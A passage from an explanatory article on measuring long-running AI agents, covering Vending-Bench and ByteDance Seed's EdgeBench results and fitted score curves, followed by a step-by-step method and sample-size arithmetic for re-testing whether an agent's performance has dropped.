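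On this test, iso solve rose from 21.9% for GPT-5.2 to 28.1% for GPT-5.5 and 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra, which did far better than Sol on ARC-AGI-3, scored 31.6%. With only 36 problems, the test can't detect a small improvement, but it would have detected one as large as Astra's on ARC-AGI-3.

Simulated businesses test the same ability with money instead of code. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each decision is easy, but a full run can take more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. Every model had some runs that went wrong, for example because the agent misread a delivery schedule, and the agents rarely recovered. The failures had no clear connection with when the model's memory filled up. These models are long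 out of date, so their profits don't show what current agents would earn. The spread between runs is still worth measuring, because the owner of a single shop could go bankrupt even if the average run is profitable.

### EdgeBench

*EdgeBench* (2026), which the research group ByteDance Seed published in July, measures whether agents improve during a run. Its 134 tasks, such as proving theorems, optimising schedules and reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal, take human experts 57 hours on average. Agents work for at least 12 hours. They can run any number of their own checks, and can submit work to a separate judge, which returns scores or comments without revealing the hidden test cases. The group tested five models, none of them its own, three times on each task. These runs and some longer experiments took about 38,000 hours in total. The table shows average scores out of 100.

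| Model | 2 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

The averages follow a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S(t) is the score after t hours, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time the model takes to reach half the ceiling, and β is how steeply the score rises. Opus 4.8's scores fit a ceiling of about 55, a t_mid of about 47 minutes and a β of 0.94. If the curve holds, another 12 hours would raise its score only from 51 to about 53. ByteDance Seed calls the curve a scaling law, but other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, and scores on single tasks have long plateaus and sudden jumps. The formula is therefore better for forecasting averages than for explaining how agents learn.

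The curve also can't show an agent getting worse. It records the best score so far, which stays the same even if the agent later ruins its own work.

A rising best score doesn't prove that the agent learned anything, because more attempts bring more lucky ones. To test this, the group gave Opus 4.8 the same 12 hours on 17 tasks in two ways. One continuous run averaged 43.0, while the best of six separate two-hour runs averaged 36.1. Keeping its earlier work clearly helped the agent, but some of the 6.9-point gap may reflect working time more than learning, since an agent that needs five hours to write a program can't finish it in a two-hour run.

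ByteDance Seed also reports that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. It chose 18 tasks on which models started at similar scores, about 7 points on average, and measured how much each model gained in two hours. GPT-5.5 gained about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, which was released seven months earlier. The trend can't continue for long on this measure, because a model that starts at 7 points can gain at most about 93.

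The feedback is more frequent than in most jobs. On the gravitational-wave task, a GPT-5.5 agent made 224 submissions in 12 hours. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0, with 27 submissions each raising it by at least 0.1 points. Good automatic tests can provide that much feedback on software, but few managers would review a report that many times.

### How to run the test again

An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent still works should plan the second test before she runs the first.

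1. Pin the version. Record the exact model, harness and effort setting. Test the finished product as well as the API, because the Claude Code faults didn't affect the API.
2. Keep an anchor set. These are private tasks that stay the same, with the same files and answer keys, at every date.
3. Draw a fresh sample each time. Choose it from recent work by the same rules, and run an unchanged open model on it to see whether the new tasks are harder.
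4. Repeat the runs at different hours and on different days. The routing fault at Anthropic was far worse at some hours than at others.
5. Compare each anchor task with itself. Subtracting its earlier pass rate from its new one removes the differences in difficulty between tasks.

If the agent does worse on the anchor tasks, the system has probably changed, or something in the test has broken. If both the agent and the open model do worse only on the fresh tasks, the work has become harder. If the agent does worse on the fresh tasks but the open model does not, the agent's skill may not carry over to the new work.

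The number of runs depends on the size of the fall she wants to detect. For two independent samples, the usual formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of runs at each date, and p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (80% power). For a fall from 60% to 55%, n is 7.85 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or about 1,530.

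Those runs have to be independent, but repeated runs of the same task are correlated. If she runs each task m times, the total number of runs has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task. Astra's results on ShellBench imply a ρ of about 0.6, so five runs per task increase the total 3.4 times. Even with unlimited repeats, she would need about 920 tasks. Using the same tasks at both dates reduces the work, because only the random variation between runs of the same task remains. The costs below use Astra's $1.10 per run on ShellBench.

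| Design | Tasks | Runs per task | Runs at each date | Cost at each date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks at each date | 1,530 | 1 | 1,530 | $1,680 |
| New tasks at each date | 1,040 | 5 | 5,200 | $5,720 |
| Same tasks at both dates | 123 | 5 | 615 | $680 |

The last row shows whether the agent has got worse on those 123 tasks, but it is weaker evidence about the rest of the agent's work. If the fall came from 5% of all tasks turning from reliable passes into reliable failures, a set of 123 might contain ten such tasks or only two. A conclusion about all of the agent's work would need about 270 tasks.

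A co-author of SWE-bench advised the public tracker to run 300 tasks five or ten times a day. On the paired calculation, five runs of each task would be enough to detect a fall of about three points, roughly the drop Anthropic found in April. At the tracker's prices, that would cost $3,000 to $4,500 a day. Most companies would do better with a cheap daily check and a full test whenever the check suggests a drop.

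### Claims that no dataset can test yet

No public dataset can show that an agent will do a job well for months. EdgeBench's longest runs last 72 hours, SlopCode Bench has about five stages per problem, and Vending-Bench simulates its business in a single run.

We also lack evidence on whether agents keep what they learn. EdgeBench doesn't test whether 12 hours on one task make an agent better at the next. Continual Learning Bench comes closest to testing this among the benchmarks ByteDance Seed compares with its own, but it has only six tasks. Nobody can yet know how much work it takes people to maintain a large program that agents wrote, because the oldest such programs are too recent.

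If a developer has retired a closed model and nobody saved its outputs, outsiders can't check its old scores. An evaluator who froze an anchor set in December 2026 and saved every output could make her first one-year comparison in December 2027.
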